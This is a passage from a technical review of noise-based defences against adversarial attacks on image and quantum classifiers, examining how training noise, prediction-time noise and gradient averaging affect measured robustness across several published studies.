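The attacker doesn't need to know the exact noise distribution. Against a defence with Gaussian noise, attacks designed for Gaussian noise left 51.5% accuracy, but attacks designed for Laplace noise left only 23.8%. Laplace noise has heavier tails and, at the same setting, a larger spread, so an attack has to change the image more to overcome it, and the two results are not at equal perturbation size. They still show that an attacker can prepare for stronger noise than the defence uses.

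#### Why training matters to these defences

Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that such defences offer almost no robustness to an attacker who knows about them, unless the network was trained with the noise. In their clearest example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights only at prediction had almost no effect on clean accuracy and gave no robustness. A standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the network to guessing. If any noise level improves robustness without harming accuracy in a network trained without noise, it lies in the very narrow range between these two values.

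Training with the noise let the network tolerate a standard deviation of 0.07. The network became more robust but lost some clean accuracy. This shows that training with the noise was necessary, but it doesn't show why. The weights may have become more robust in themselves, or training may only have let the network tolerate strong noise at prediction. Dziedzic and Krishnan doubt that regularisation explains the whole benefit. They compare noise in both phases with noise at prediction only, so A(1,0,0), which would test this, is missing.

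### Random self-ensemble, phase by phase

Liu and colleagues had included that missing condition two years earlier, in their paper on random self-ensemble. For each prediction, they averaged the probabilities from about ten noisy runs. On CIFAR-10, they reported 86.1% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 48% for the best earlier defence they tested and less than 10% for an unprotected network.

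They also trained and tested the network under four conditions: with noise in both training and prediction, in training only, at prediction only, and in neither. All four are needed to separate the effects of training noise and inference noise without choosing which to count first. Whenever there was noise at prediction, the attack took it into account.

Liu and colleagues plot their results as curves and describe two of them in the text. With noise at prediction only, accuracy was about 20% before any attack, so A(0,1,1) can't be much above 20% at any attack strength. With noise in training only, accuracy fell under weaker attacks than it did with the full method. They conclude that averaging over noisy predictions is crucial.

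The description of the training-only condition is slightly ambiguous, because the text describes a model with no noise layer at prediction but the formula beside it still contains the noise. If the formula were right, the experiment would compare one noisy prediction with an average of several. According to the caption, the noise was on only during training, which supports reading the condition as A(1,0,0).

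On that reading, noise at prediction increased the measured robustness of a network trained with it, although the same noise made a network trained without it nearly useless. The experiment can't show whether the increase was real protection, because it doesn't include A(1,0,1), the attack computed on a noise-free copy of the network.

Comparing networks at the same value of c (the attack's weight on causing a misclassification) can also mislead, because the same c can produce perturbations of different sizes on different networks. In the 2020 tests by Dziedzic and Krishnan, c = 0.4 produced perturbations with an average L2 size of 0.63 against random self-ensemble and 0.57 against an adversarially trained network.

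#### Later tests

Dziedzic and Krishnan's 2020 tests are the more informative re-evaluation of random self-ensemble. They used the noise levels that Liu and colleagues recommended, 0.2 at the input and 0.1 elsewhere, in a ResNet-20 with 88% clean accuracy. PGD that averaged ten gradients reduced the network's accuracy by about ten points more than ordinary PGD did, and averaging more gradients had diminishing returns.

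They take this as a sign that the defence masks its gradients. The ten points do show some masking, but if more averaging hardly helps, the remaining robustness could be real, or the attack could have another weakness. The Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, couldn't settle this because it follows the decision boundary, which moves on every run. Only about 20% of its starting images stayed misclassified when the attack tested them again.

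In the 2019 comparison, the attack success rate against Gaussian noise was 100%, but the noise was ten times weaker than recommended. Wang and colleagues weakened it because the recommended noise reduced their small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy to 60%. Their result therefore doesn't show that the stronger noise, which the ResNet-20 tolerated, would also fail.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also question whether the ensemble helps. Averaging over noisy runs improves predictions when a single run is usually right, but makes them worse when a strong attack has made a single run usually wrong, as in the linear example.

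### Parametric noise injection

Parametric noise injection, by Rakin and colleagues, learns the strength of the noise as a coefficient for each layer. The coefficient starts at 0.25 and multiplies the standard deviation of the layer's weights. As with random self-ensemble, the noise is on during both training and prediction.

Ordinary training removed nearly all of it. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every coefficient fell below 0.01 and accuracy under PGD was 0%. The noise raises the training loss, so gradient descent turns it down. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the method with adversarial training, using the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones:

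| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with no noise while making the training attacks | 71.0% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, with noise while making the training attacks | 84.9% | 54.5% | 45.9% |

In the second row, the noise was off while the attacks used for training were computed. This is not a quenched-noise test, which changes the attack on a finished network. The network also failed to train properly. One coefficient reached 5.9, which Rakin and colleagues put down to a probable gradient explosion. The network's low accuracy is therefore weak evidence about noise-free attacks.

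The 45.9% in the last row was 6.8 points better than adversarial training without noise, and clean accuracy was 1.1 points better. Rakin and colleagues treat a gain in both as a sign of real regularisation, because they reason that a defence that only randomises gradients should lose some clean accuracy.

#### Passing the checklist while masking the gradient

In 2022, Popovic and colleagues tested parametric noise injection in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They were responding to the many papers since 2018 that had treated the absence of Athalye and colleagues' five symptoms as proof that a random defence did not mask gradients. Parametric noise injection had passed this test.

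Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S, a network with the transformer design, on all 1,000. All the networks had adversarial training at the budget used for the later attack, so the baseline without noise was a fair one. They attacked with ten steps of PGD from five random starts. Averaging used 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. These are the results for weight noise with one coefficient per layer, in per cent:

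| Network and L∞ budget | Clean, no noise | Clean, noise | PGD, no noise | PGD, noise, one gradient | PGD, noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.1 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

When the attack used one gradient per step, noise seemed to add almost ten points to ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255. When the attack averaged several gradients per step, the noisy network was more than six points worse than the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy versions, including some with noise on the activations. The gaps are about three to eight points for ResNet-50 but only one or two for DeiT-S, where variation between training runs could account for some of them.

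A defence can pass the checklist and still depend on masking. In the earlier example, a pixel's gradient has the wrong sign on 40% of draws. An attacker who uses one draw per step still moves the pixel the right way 60% of the time, so ten steps make about two steps of net progress. More steps and a larger budget both help this attack, and it can easily beat a single step, a black-box attack or random search, so none of the five symptoms appears. Yet averaging 16 gradients per step would increase the net progress over the same ten steps from about two steps to nearly seven.

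The table also counts against the argument from clean accuracy. At 4/255, noise raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by almost four points but lowered its robustness under the better attack. One plausible reason is that the noise weakened the attacks used in adversarial training. A network that trains on weaker attacks would tend to keep more clean accuracy and learn less robustness.

A quenched-noise attack would test this explanation. If noise had spoiled the adversarial training, A(1,0,0) should be below A(0,0,0), a negative training effect. If A(1,0,0) were higher than A(0,0,0), the damage would come from the noise at prediction.

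Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, and caution that even this won't catch every case.

### HyCAS, a defence from 2026

The noise settings used in attacks are still a problem in current work. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCAS, which replaces each convolution in a network with three parallel streams. One stream uses random filters, and all three have attention noise, which multiplies each feature by 1 + m, where m is a random mask value between 0 and 1. The noise is on during training and prediction, and the networks tested against L∞ attacks also had adversarial training.

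On CIFAR-10, the full design has 70.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 66.7% without the attention noise. The noise was either present in both training and inference or absent from both, so the 3.4-point difference could come from either phase.

Dhar and colleagues tested HyCAS with frozen-noise attacks. They drew the masks and random filters once, kept them fixed while computing the perturbation, and drew new ones to classify the result. They argue that fixed noise keeps the gradient well defined, which suggests that the robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. But some of the attacks may have failed only because the noise changed before classification. Their account of the evaluation includes no attack that averages gradients or switches the noise off, though they note that averaging has often defeated earlier random defences.

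On a set of chest X-rays, HyCAS has 89.5% clean accuracy and 88.6% under a 20-step APGD attack at 8/255, a loss of 0.9 points. The adversarially trained network loses 14.4 points under the same attack. HyCAS could be that robust, but the loss would also be very small if the perturbation transferred poorly.

Another reason for caution is that one set of the HyCAS figures may be a copying error. Dhar and colleagues report results for plain PGD and for APGD, which adjusts its own step size and is usually stronger, on four sets of medical images at two budgets. For the adversarially trained network, APGD always gives the lower accuracy. For HyCAS, the two attacks give identical results in all eight cases, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation. Two separate measurements are very unlikely to agree so closely.

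HyCAS also comes with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the prediction. Such a proof would hold whatever attack is used. On CIFAR-10, the certificate covers 12.5% of images at a radius of 2.0, which is large enough to include every L∞ perturbation of 8/255. This is far below the 70.1% measured with PGD. The certificate applies to predictions averaged over many noise draws.

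Part of the proof also assumes that the attention mask m is independent of the features h it multiplies. This is doubtful because, according to the appendix, the network computes attention maps from those features and then adds noise to the maps. If m changes with h, the slope of (1 + m)h has an extra term, h times the slope of m, and can exceed the limit of 2 on which the proof depends.

An attacker could switch off the attention noise by replacing each mask with its average. This wouldn't work for the random filters, because their weights are Gaussian with a mean of zero, so the average filter is all zeros. As with the switching network, the useful tests are to average gradients over many draws and to score the frozen-noise attack on the draw it was made for. If accuracy were much lower on that draw than on a new one, the difference would show how much of HyCAS's measured robustness depends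 on redrawing the noise after the attack.

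## Networks trained with noise and run without it

Some designers add noise during training and remove it before deployment. The deployed network is deterministic, so its accuracy under an ordinary attack is A(1,0,0). Subtracting the attacked accuracy of a matched network that never had noise gives the training effect directly. Most published results show a benefit, but they come from small networks and few training runs, and the compared networks often differ in more than the noise.

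### Computing errors as training noise

A graphics processor has to finish each calculation within one tick of its clock. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the voltage drops and the clock speed stays the same, some signals arrive late and the result contains a wrong bit. Omidi and colleagues trained image classifiers on a processor in this state, lowering the voltage from 1.031 volts to the lowest level at which training still finished reliably, which was 0.806 or 0.837 volts depending on the network. This also cut power use by 34 to 39%.

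The networks were LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, and the data were MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers trained the networks with and without adversarial training, in each case at both normal and reduced voltage, using the same random seeds and settings. After training, every network ran at normal voltage. The researchers attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD at a step size of 0.007, increasing the perturbation budget until accuracy approached zero.

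The low-voltage network was more accurate at every budget where either network still had some accuracy. This held with and without adversarial training, though the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3. Omidi and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't list the values, and they report neither error bars nor the number of training runs.

The attack looks adequate. The networks are deterministic, so random gradients can't have weakened it, and 100 steps of 0.007 are enough to cross any budget up to 0.7. Accuracy near zero at large budgets also suggests that the gradients were informative. A gradient-free attack would have been a useful check at smaller budgets, where a saturated loss could still have made the attack fail on some images.

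#### The same seed does not give the same run

Matching the seeds of two runs does not isolate the effect of voltage, because neural network training can amplify tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice with every seed fixed. In the second run they changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic allows. After three passes through the training data, the two accuracies were more than ten points apart.

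The finished networks scored 90.0% and 90.12%, but networks with similar scores can still make different predictions on many images. When Summers and Dinneen varied the seeds, pairs of networks disagreed on about 10.7% of test images, and over many runs the one-bit changes caused nearly as much variation as new seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) similarly reports that multiplying one weight by 1.001 led to disagreement on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for different seeds.

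A single computing error early in training has much the same effect as changing the random seed. A network trained at low voltage therefore differs from an otherwise identical one trained at normal voltage in both voltage and, in effect, seed. Only several runs at each voltage can separate the two effects.

The direction of the result is still unlikely to be luck. Three networks with two kinds of training give at least six comparisons, and low voltage did better in all of them. If each comparison were a coin toss, six out of six would happen once in 64 times. But luck could account for much of the size of the gaps.

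The mechanism is also in question. Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times at each voltage and compared the results bit by bit to characterise the errors. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the mantissa, the part of a number that holds its digits rather than its scale, and most were among the less significant digits. Running a trained network at the lower voltage hardly changed its accuracy.

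Omidi and colleagues suggest that many tiny errors add up to a form of regularisation. The errors seem too small for the usual explanation, which is that noise adds a penalty that grows with its variance. If a typical error is one part in 10,000, its variance is a million times smaller than the variance of noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the signal.

Ordinary half-precision (16-bit) training would be an easy control, because it rounds each arithmetic result by up to about one part in 2,000. If small arithmetic errors make networks robust, this rounding should too, at normal voltage.

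### Weight noise for analog chips

Analog chips make much larger errors. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used an IBM chip that stores each weight as the conductance of tiny memory devices. The stored values are slightly wrong from the start, and they fluctuate each time the chip uses them. To prepare a CIFAR-10 network for the chip, the researchers trained a finished network further with noise on its weights.

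The retrained network was also tested in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with no noise, and attacks succeeded less often against it than against the original. This was true for PGD, which uses gradients, and for Square and OnePixel, which do not, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because only the noisy network had the extra training. A fair baseline would retrain the original network for the same length of time without noise.

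Another result suggests that the defence may not need randomness. Rounding the retrained network's weights to 4 bits and its activations to 8 bits made the attacks succeed even less often, although the rounded network was deterministic. Attacks on the chip succeeded less often still, but the researchers computed those perturbations on a simulated copy, so some attacks may have transferred poorly.

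### A quantum classifier with averaged noise

Filardo also attributes robustness to training noise, in a simulated quantum circuit that detects network intrusions. NSL-KDD, the main dataset, contains records of network connections, each with 41 features and a label of normal or attack. Filardo compressed each record's features to four numbers and fed each number to its own qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Filardo used 490 records for training and 210 for testing.

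After each of the circuit's three layers, a depolarising channel of strength γ acts on every qubit. With probability γ, it applies one of three equally likely errors. One of them leaves the measured value as it is, and the other two reverse its sign. On average, the value is therefore multiplied by:

(1 − γ) + γ/3 − 2γ/3 = 1 − 4γ/3

At γ = 0.30, this factor is 0.6. Over three layers it becomes 0.6³, or 0.216.

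The simulation computes this average exactly, without drawing any errors, so the same input always gives the same score and the same gradient. The noise still changes the function the circuit computes, but it doesn't make the attacker's gradient random, so averaging over draws would have no effect.

The results, in per cent, with ε = 0.3 for the L∞ attacks and 0.5 for the L2 attacks on the compressed features:

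| Data and number of runs | Attack | No noise | γ = 0.30 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, one run | None | 89.5 | 89.0 | |
| NSL-KDD, one run | PGD, L∞, 5 steps | 79.0 | 85.2 | |
| NSL-KDD, seven runs | None | 94.1 | 91.8 | 0.07 |
| NSL-KDD, seven runs | PGD, L∞, 20 steps | 62.4 | 79.0 | 0.044 |
| NSL-KDD, seven runs | PGD, L2, 20 steps | 59.8 | 68.8 | 0.07 |
| UNSW-NB15, three runs | None | 87.2 | 79.3 | |
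| UNSW-NB15, three runs | PGD, L∞, 20 steps | 40.9 | 45.2 | |
| UNSW-NB15, three runs | PGD, L2, 20 steps | 31.8 | 38.7 | |

The 85.2% comes from a single run, and its lead over the noise-free circuit is 13 test records. In the same run, weaker noise (γ = 0.05) gave 78.1%, slightly below the noise-free circuit's result.

The seven-run test is better evidence, but the average gain of 16.6 points is misleading. Two of the seven noise-free circuits fell below 50% under the L∞ attack, one of them to 20%. Since all seven averaged 62.4%, the other five must have averaged between 73% and 79%, close to the noisy circuits' 79.0%. Most of the gain therefore comes from avoiding a few very bad runs. Filardo also considers this stability the most reliable effect. A defender could get some of the same benefit without noise by training several circuits and keeping the one that does best under attack on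 separate validation data.

The p-value of 0.044 is also weak support. Filardo tested three attacks on the seven pairs of circuits, and a Bonferroni correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017.

On UNSW-NB15, a second intrusion dataset, training noise raised robust accuracy under the L∞ attack by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The robust accuracies varied between runs with standard deviations of 16 and 20 points, so three runs are too few to establish a gain this small.

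### Why a smaller gradient is no protection

The noise shrinks the circuit's response to its input, but Filardo's sign argument rules out this shrinkage as a defence against L∞ attacks. Multiplying a gradient of (+0.5, −0.2) by 0.216 gives about (+0.11, −0.04), which has the same signs, so PGD takes exactly the same steps. Filardo credits the robustness to training with the noise.

The shrinkage protects against neither kind of attack, although Filardo expects it to matter for L2 attacks, where the size of the gradient counts. The margin shrinks by the same factor as the gradient. Without the noise, a record with a margin of 0.4 is misclassified if the attack lowers its score by 0.5. With the noise, the margin is 0.086 and the attack lowers the score by 0.108, so the record is still misclassified.

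Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, prove a general version of this for noise that acts on all the qubits together. If there are K classes and the noise-free circuit gives a class the probability y, the noisy circuit gives it:

p/K + (1 − p)y

With two classes and p = 0.5, a probability of 58.9% becomes 54.5%. The order of the class probabilities never changes, so the noisy circuit gives every input the same label as the noise-free one.

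Du and colleagues also use the noise to derive a guarantee on how far an attacker can move an input without changing its label. But the circuits with and without noise label every input identically, so they have the same adversarial examples. With exact averages, the guarantee describes robustness that the noise-free circuit already had.

#### Noise on each qubit separately

The sign argument works for the noise that Du and colleagues studied, but Filardo's channel acts on each qubit separately. In each layer, the noise multiplies a part of the score that depends on one qubit by 0.6, and a part that depends on two qubits by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Filardo's proof assumes that the number of qubits involved stays the same from layer to layer, but the circuit's entangling gates can change it, so different parts of the score can shrink by different factors.

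Unequal shrinkage can reverse the sign of a gradient. Suppose a two-qubit part contributes +1.0 to the gradient and a one-qubit part contributes −0.7, for a total of +0.3. If one noisy layer shrinks these contributions to +0.36 and −0.42, the total becomes −0.06, and PGD would move that feature in the opposite direction. Noise at prediction could therefore affect both the attack and the labels in this circuit, contrary to the sign argument.

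Filardo inferred the role of training from that argument and did not test it. Every noisy circuit had the channel on during both training and prediction, so the reported comparison is between A(1,1,1) and A(0,0,0). Filardo therefore has no experiment to support the statement that noise at prediction alone would not harden a circuit.

The two missing experiments would run the noise-trained circuits at γ = 0 and the circuits trained without noise at γ = 0.30. Both would take little compute, since each circuit has only four qubits. Each would need a new decision threshold, because the noise changes the scale of the score.

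#### Noise added only at prediction

Others have run an experiment close to the missing one. Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks Under Depolarization Noise*, added depolarising noise to circuits that had trained without it. One circuit sorted images from two CIFAR-10 classes, using features extracted from the images:

| | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
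| Clean accuracy | 82.5% | 79.0% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.03 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

The two-point gain amounts to four of the 200 test images, and the noise reduced the number of correct answers on clean images by seven. At the higher noise levels, the circuit did no better than chance. For some other two-class tasks, noise helped at larger attack budgets, but typically after accuracy had fallen to about 50% or lower. It did not help on handwritten-digit tasks with four or ten classes.

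These results support Filardo's claim about prediction noise better than the sign argument does. They also show that the noise did more than rescale the two class probabilities, because rescaling alone would have left clean accuracy at 82.5%.

#### When the average becomes a sample

Real quantum hardware can't compute the exact average, so it has to run the circuit repeatedly and estimate the score from the outcomes. In an example from Du and colleagues, the exact score for the correct class after an attack was 53.0%. An estimate from 50 runs was 44.3%, which changed the label, and an estimate from 5,000 runs was 53.9%.

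The labels and the attacker's gradients would then be random, as in the noisy image classifiers. Filardo recommends averaging gradients when testing such a system. The simulated results don't measure how much protection the extra randomness would give.

### Noise written into the loss

Arous and colleagues had already replaced random draws with formulas in ordinary image classifiers. In *May the Noise be with you* (Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2023), the training loss assumes Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the first layer's weighted sums. Formulas then carry the mean and variance of each value through the later layers. The loss is:

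mean squared error − average probability that the correct class beats each other class

If the correct class k and another class i have mean outputs μₖ and μᵢ and standard deviations σₖ and σᵢ, the probability that k beats i is

Φ( (μₖ − μᵢ) / √(σₖ² + σᵢ²) )

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. With means of 1.0 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.3, the correct class wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 0.6, it wins 76% of the time, so the network gains more from widening the gap. (The final version of the loss in the paper has the two means the wrong way round, which would reward wrong answers. This is presumably a misprint.)

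Arous and colleagues used PGD to attack small convolutional networks that were trained with noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and run without it. They found that networks trained with a larger σ were more robust. They plot the results as curves but don't give the accuracies as numbers.

The comparison uses the noise settings that define the training effect, A(1,0,0) minus A(0,0,0), but the new loss may differ from the baseline's in more than the noise term. The description of the experiments omits the baseline's loss. If the baseline used cross-entropy, part of the gain could come from switching to squared error. A baseline trained with squared error alone would show how much the noise term adds.

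The formulas also approximate real noise only roughly. For example, if a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and its mean input is −2σ, noise activates it on only 2.3% of draws. The variance of its output is about 0.6% of σ², but the formula assigns it the full σ². Networks trained with these formulas therefore may not resemble networks trained on actual noise samples.

Training can also set σ. In one experiment, σ started at 1.9 and settled at 0.7, whereas in parametric noise injection, ordinary training turned the noise almost completely off. Training with this particular loss therefore keeps some noise, but that is not evidence that 0.7 gives the most robustness.

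#### The comparison with adversarial training

Arous and colleagues claim robustness similar to that of adversarial training, but their side-by-side comparison is of clean accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell as σ grew, and also as the budget used in adversarial training grew. They present this as a parallel and say they did not intend a quantitative comparison. The parallel is weak evidence of similar robustness, because almost any regulariser lowers clean accuracy when it is strong enough.

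Filardo compared training with Gaussian noise to adversarial training on UNSW-NB15, using conventional neural networks and 20 steps of PGD under the L∞ norm. Robust accuracy was 55.3% for an undefended network, 57.3% for one trained with Gaussian noise, and 70.6% for an adversarially trained one. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) likewise reports that quantum classifiers did noticeably better when their training data included adversarial examples than when it included randomly perturbed ones.

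#### Using the formula to attack

An attacker can use the same closed-form loss against a network that adds noise at prediction. Arous and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that adds Gaussian noise to its first layer whenever it makes a prediction. They differentiated the loss with respect to the image, instead of averaging gradients over many noise draws, and took one FGSM step. At σ = 0.6, the noisy network was almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one.

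This needs so little computation because the formulas pass each unit's mean through the network exactly as if there were no noise. The attack therefore backpropagates through the noise-free network, and σ changes only how much weight each wrong class gets in the loss. This is almost a quenched-noise attack scored with the noise back on. The paper doesn't report whether the attacked network was trained with noise, so the result could be close to either A(0,0,1) or A(1,0,1).

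Like other quenched-noise attacks, this one gets no gradient from units that only noise would activate. It also took only one step. Both limitations weaken the attack, so its success at σ = 0.6 is good evidence that the noise gave little protection at that level. A failure at another noise level would have been much weaker evidence that the noise protected the network.

### Would ordinary regularisation do as well?

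Even an accurate measurement of the training effect does not show whether the noise itself is needed. For a linear model trained with squared loss, adding noise to the features is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty on large weights. Wiemann (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derives related penalties for two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise penalises curvature, and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white, approximately penalises how fast the outputs change with the input. A designer could add either penalty directly to the loss instead of training with noise.

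The undervolting, quantum and closed-form experiments do not include such a baseline. The fairest one would be a network trained without noise but with a weight or gradient penalty, with the penalty tuned until the network's clean accuracy matched that of the noise-trained network. If the two were equally robust, the training effect would be real, but a designer could get it without noise.

This control matters most for the undervolted networks. Their noise was too weak to affect a finished network's predictions, so even a mild penalty might have the same effect. A simple penalty is less likely to be an adequate substitute for the noise in the noise-trained speech network, because the formulas that equate noise with a penalty assume small noise, and this noise was nearly as large as the average signal.

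## Correlated noise in activations, a 2026 experiment

Most of the defences so far draw their noise independently for each pixel, unit or weight. In a 2026 experiment, researchers instead used correlated noise, in which many units rise or fall together on each draw. They shaped the correlations to match the way an attack disturbs the network. At the same total strength, this noise gave much higher measured accuracy under strong attacks than independent noise did. But the researchers never switched the noise off in a network trained with it, so the source of the gain is unclear.

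### Earlier ways of shaping the noise

Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extended parametric noise injection, which learns the strength of independent noise. Their method also learns correlations between weights:

noise = √λ · a + V b

Here a holds one independent normal draw per weight, and λ sets the variance of each. All the weights share the five draws in b, and the learned matrix V sets how much each draw shifts each weight. A layer with 1,000 weights needs 6,000 noise settings, compared with about 500,000 for an unrestricted covariance matrix.

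The 2026 experiment combined correlated activation noise with adversarial training. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had 48.8% accuracy against seven-step PGD, compared with 46.1% for independent noise and 39.1% for no noise. Its clean accuracy was 78.5%, about four points lower than with independent noise.

Accuracy fell to about 33% when the attack ran much longer than seven steps, so seven were too few. The researchers plotted longer attacks only for the network with correlated noise, so its lead may not have lasted. They interpret the decline under stronger attacks as a sign of true robustness, but Popovic and colleagues later found that parametric noise injection could pass such checks while masking its gradient. The researchers also report no gradient averaging.

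Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues used theory to choose the correlations in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021). They derived an upper bound on the gap between a noisy network's clean and attacked performance. Aligning the noise with the classifier's weights tightens this bound. In a linear classifier with score w · x, noise along w makes the score vary randomly, so an attack that shifts the score by a fixed amount has less effect. This noise also lowers clean accuracy.

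The 2026 researchers say almost the opposite, that the ideal noise should vary least perpendicular to the decision boundary (along w in a linear classifier). Such noise would preserve clean accuracy, but it couldn't hide an attack on a linear classifier at prediction time.

### How the experiment builds its noise

The researchers began with an ordinary convolutional network. They attacked images and recorded how each attack changed the activations in one layer. The covariance matrix of these changes gives the variance of each unit's change and shows which units change together. They rescaled the matrix so that its trace, the sum of the units' variances, equalled a chosen noise strength. They added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer and retrained all the later layers on clean images for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

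Suppose an attack moves a layer's two units by +2 and +1 on half the images, and by −2 and −1 on the other half. These shifts have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 2. Rescaling the covariance matrix to a trace of 2 gives variances of 1.6 and 0.4 and a covariance of 0.8.

The researchers compared this full-covariance noise with two simpler kinds. Diagonal noise keeps the separate variances but drops the correlation. Identity noise gives every unit the same variance, which is 1 in this example. All three have the same total variance but distribute it differently:

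| Noise | Variance in the attack's direction | Variance at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Diagonal | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Identity | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a layer with thousands of units, the contrast can be much greater, because identity noise spreads its variance over thousands of directions.

Concentrating the noise in this way could change the weights. For the linear classifier, independent training noise added a penalty of σ²‖w‖². With noise of covariance C, the penalty becomes wᵀCw, which is large only for weights that respond to the noisy directions. Retraining with this noise should therefore make the later layers less sensitive to the directions in which attacks move the activations.

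The same noise could also hide an attack during prediction, or disturb the attacker's gradient more than independent noise of the same total strength would. Better results with full covariance therefore fit all three explanations of why noise helps.

### Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST

The main tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. With ε = 0.16 and a noise strength of 2.0, the accuracies were, in per cent:

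| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| PGD | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| FGM, one step | 50 | 39 | 35 | 16 |
| Square, no gradients | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |

AutoPGD is another name for APGD, and FGM is the fast gradient method. The budget of 0.16 is large. It allows a change of about 41 of the 255 brightness levels if it limits the change to each pixel, as is usual for these attacks.

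The paper's main text gives 55% for AutoPGD at a similar budget, but its table gives 33%. The table is the better source because it reports a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 35%, and its AutoPGD and PGD results agree closely.

The network without noise went through the same retraining and scored 0%, so the extra training alone did not produce the robustness.

Correlations, measured by comparing full-covariance noise with diagonal noise, added 25 points of accuracy under AutoPGD and 22 under PGD, but only 11 under FGM and 4 under Square. They helped most against the attacks that rely most on gradients, as they would if they masked the gradient. But the network with diagonal noise also kept more of its accuracy under the weaker attacks, so there was less lost accuracy for correlations to recover.

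Adversarial training did better than correlated noise. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 74% with adversarial training, when 80% of the training examples were adversarial, and 57% with full-covariance noise. Both defences are fitted using attacked images, although the noise method needs them only to estimate a covariance matrix. Independent Gaussian noise added to the input image also generally protected better than full-covariance noise at low and medium budgets.

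#### A check on a vision transformer

The researchers repeated the test on a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 to over 98% accuracy and added noise after its first block. The best noise strength was 1 at ε = 4/255 and 4 at ε = 8/255. At those settings, full covariance gave significantly higher accuracy under PGD.

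Each condition had only four runs. In a two-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, four runs against four can give p < 0.05 only if every run in one group beats every run in the other. The advantage was therefore consistent, at least at the noise strengths chosen for their good results. This shows that the effect isn't limited to one architecture or dataset, but it doesn't separate the effect of noise during training from its effect during prediction either.

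### What the attack may have missed

The researchers do not report averaging gradients. If each attack step used one draw from the noisy network, the 33% is A(1,1,1) under an attack that may be much too weak. Gradient averaging lowered the accuracy of Popovic and colleagues' noisy ResNet-50 by 16 points at 4/255. The same drop here would remove about half of the 33%, but the two networks differ too much to predict the actual drop.

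If the perturbations were instead computed on the original network, before the noise and retraining, then testing them on the noisy network would resemble A(1,0,1), except that the attacker would have used outdated weights in the later layers. Part of the 33% could then be due to poor transfer between the two networks.

The accuracies fit either possibility. The 0% accuracy of the network without noise doesn't rule out transferred attacks, since retraining without noise may have changed the later layers too little to stop those attacks from working.

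The Square attack partly compensates for the missing checks because it uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that seem to help. Accuracy was far higher under Square than under PGD, so the results don't show one common symptom of masking, which is a black-box attack beating a white-box one.

However, noise also interferes with Square. If a change raises the loss by 0.1, but each measurement of the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3, the attack would wrongly reject that change about 41% of the time. The 75% result under Square is therefore weak evidence of real robustness.

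Results on ordinary image changes show that correlated noise can help without gradient masking. With noise shaped to motion blur, the network scored 64% on blurred images, compared with 29% for diagonal noise and 30% for no noise. Blurring an image doesn't involve computing a gradient, so masking can't explain the 34-point gain over no noise. Later layers may have learned to ignore the effects of blur, which would explain the gain well.

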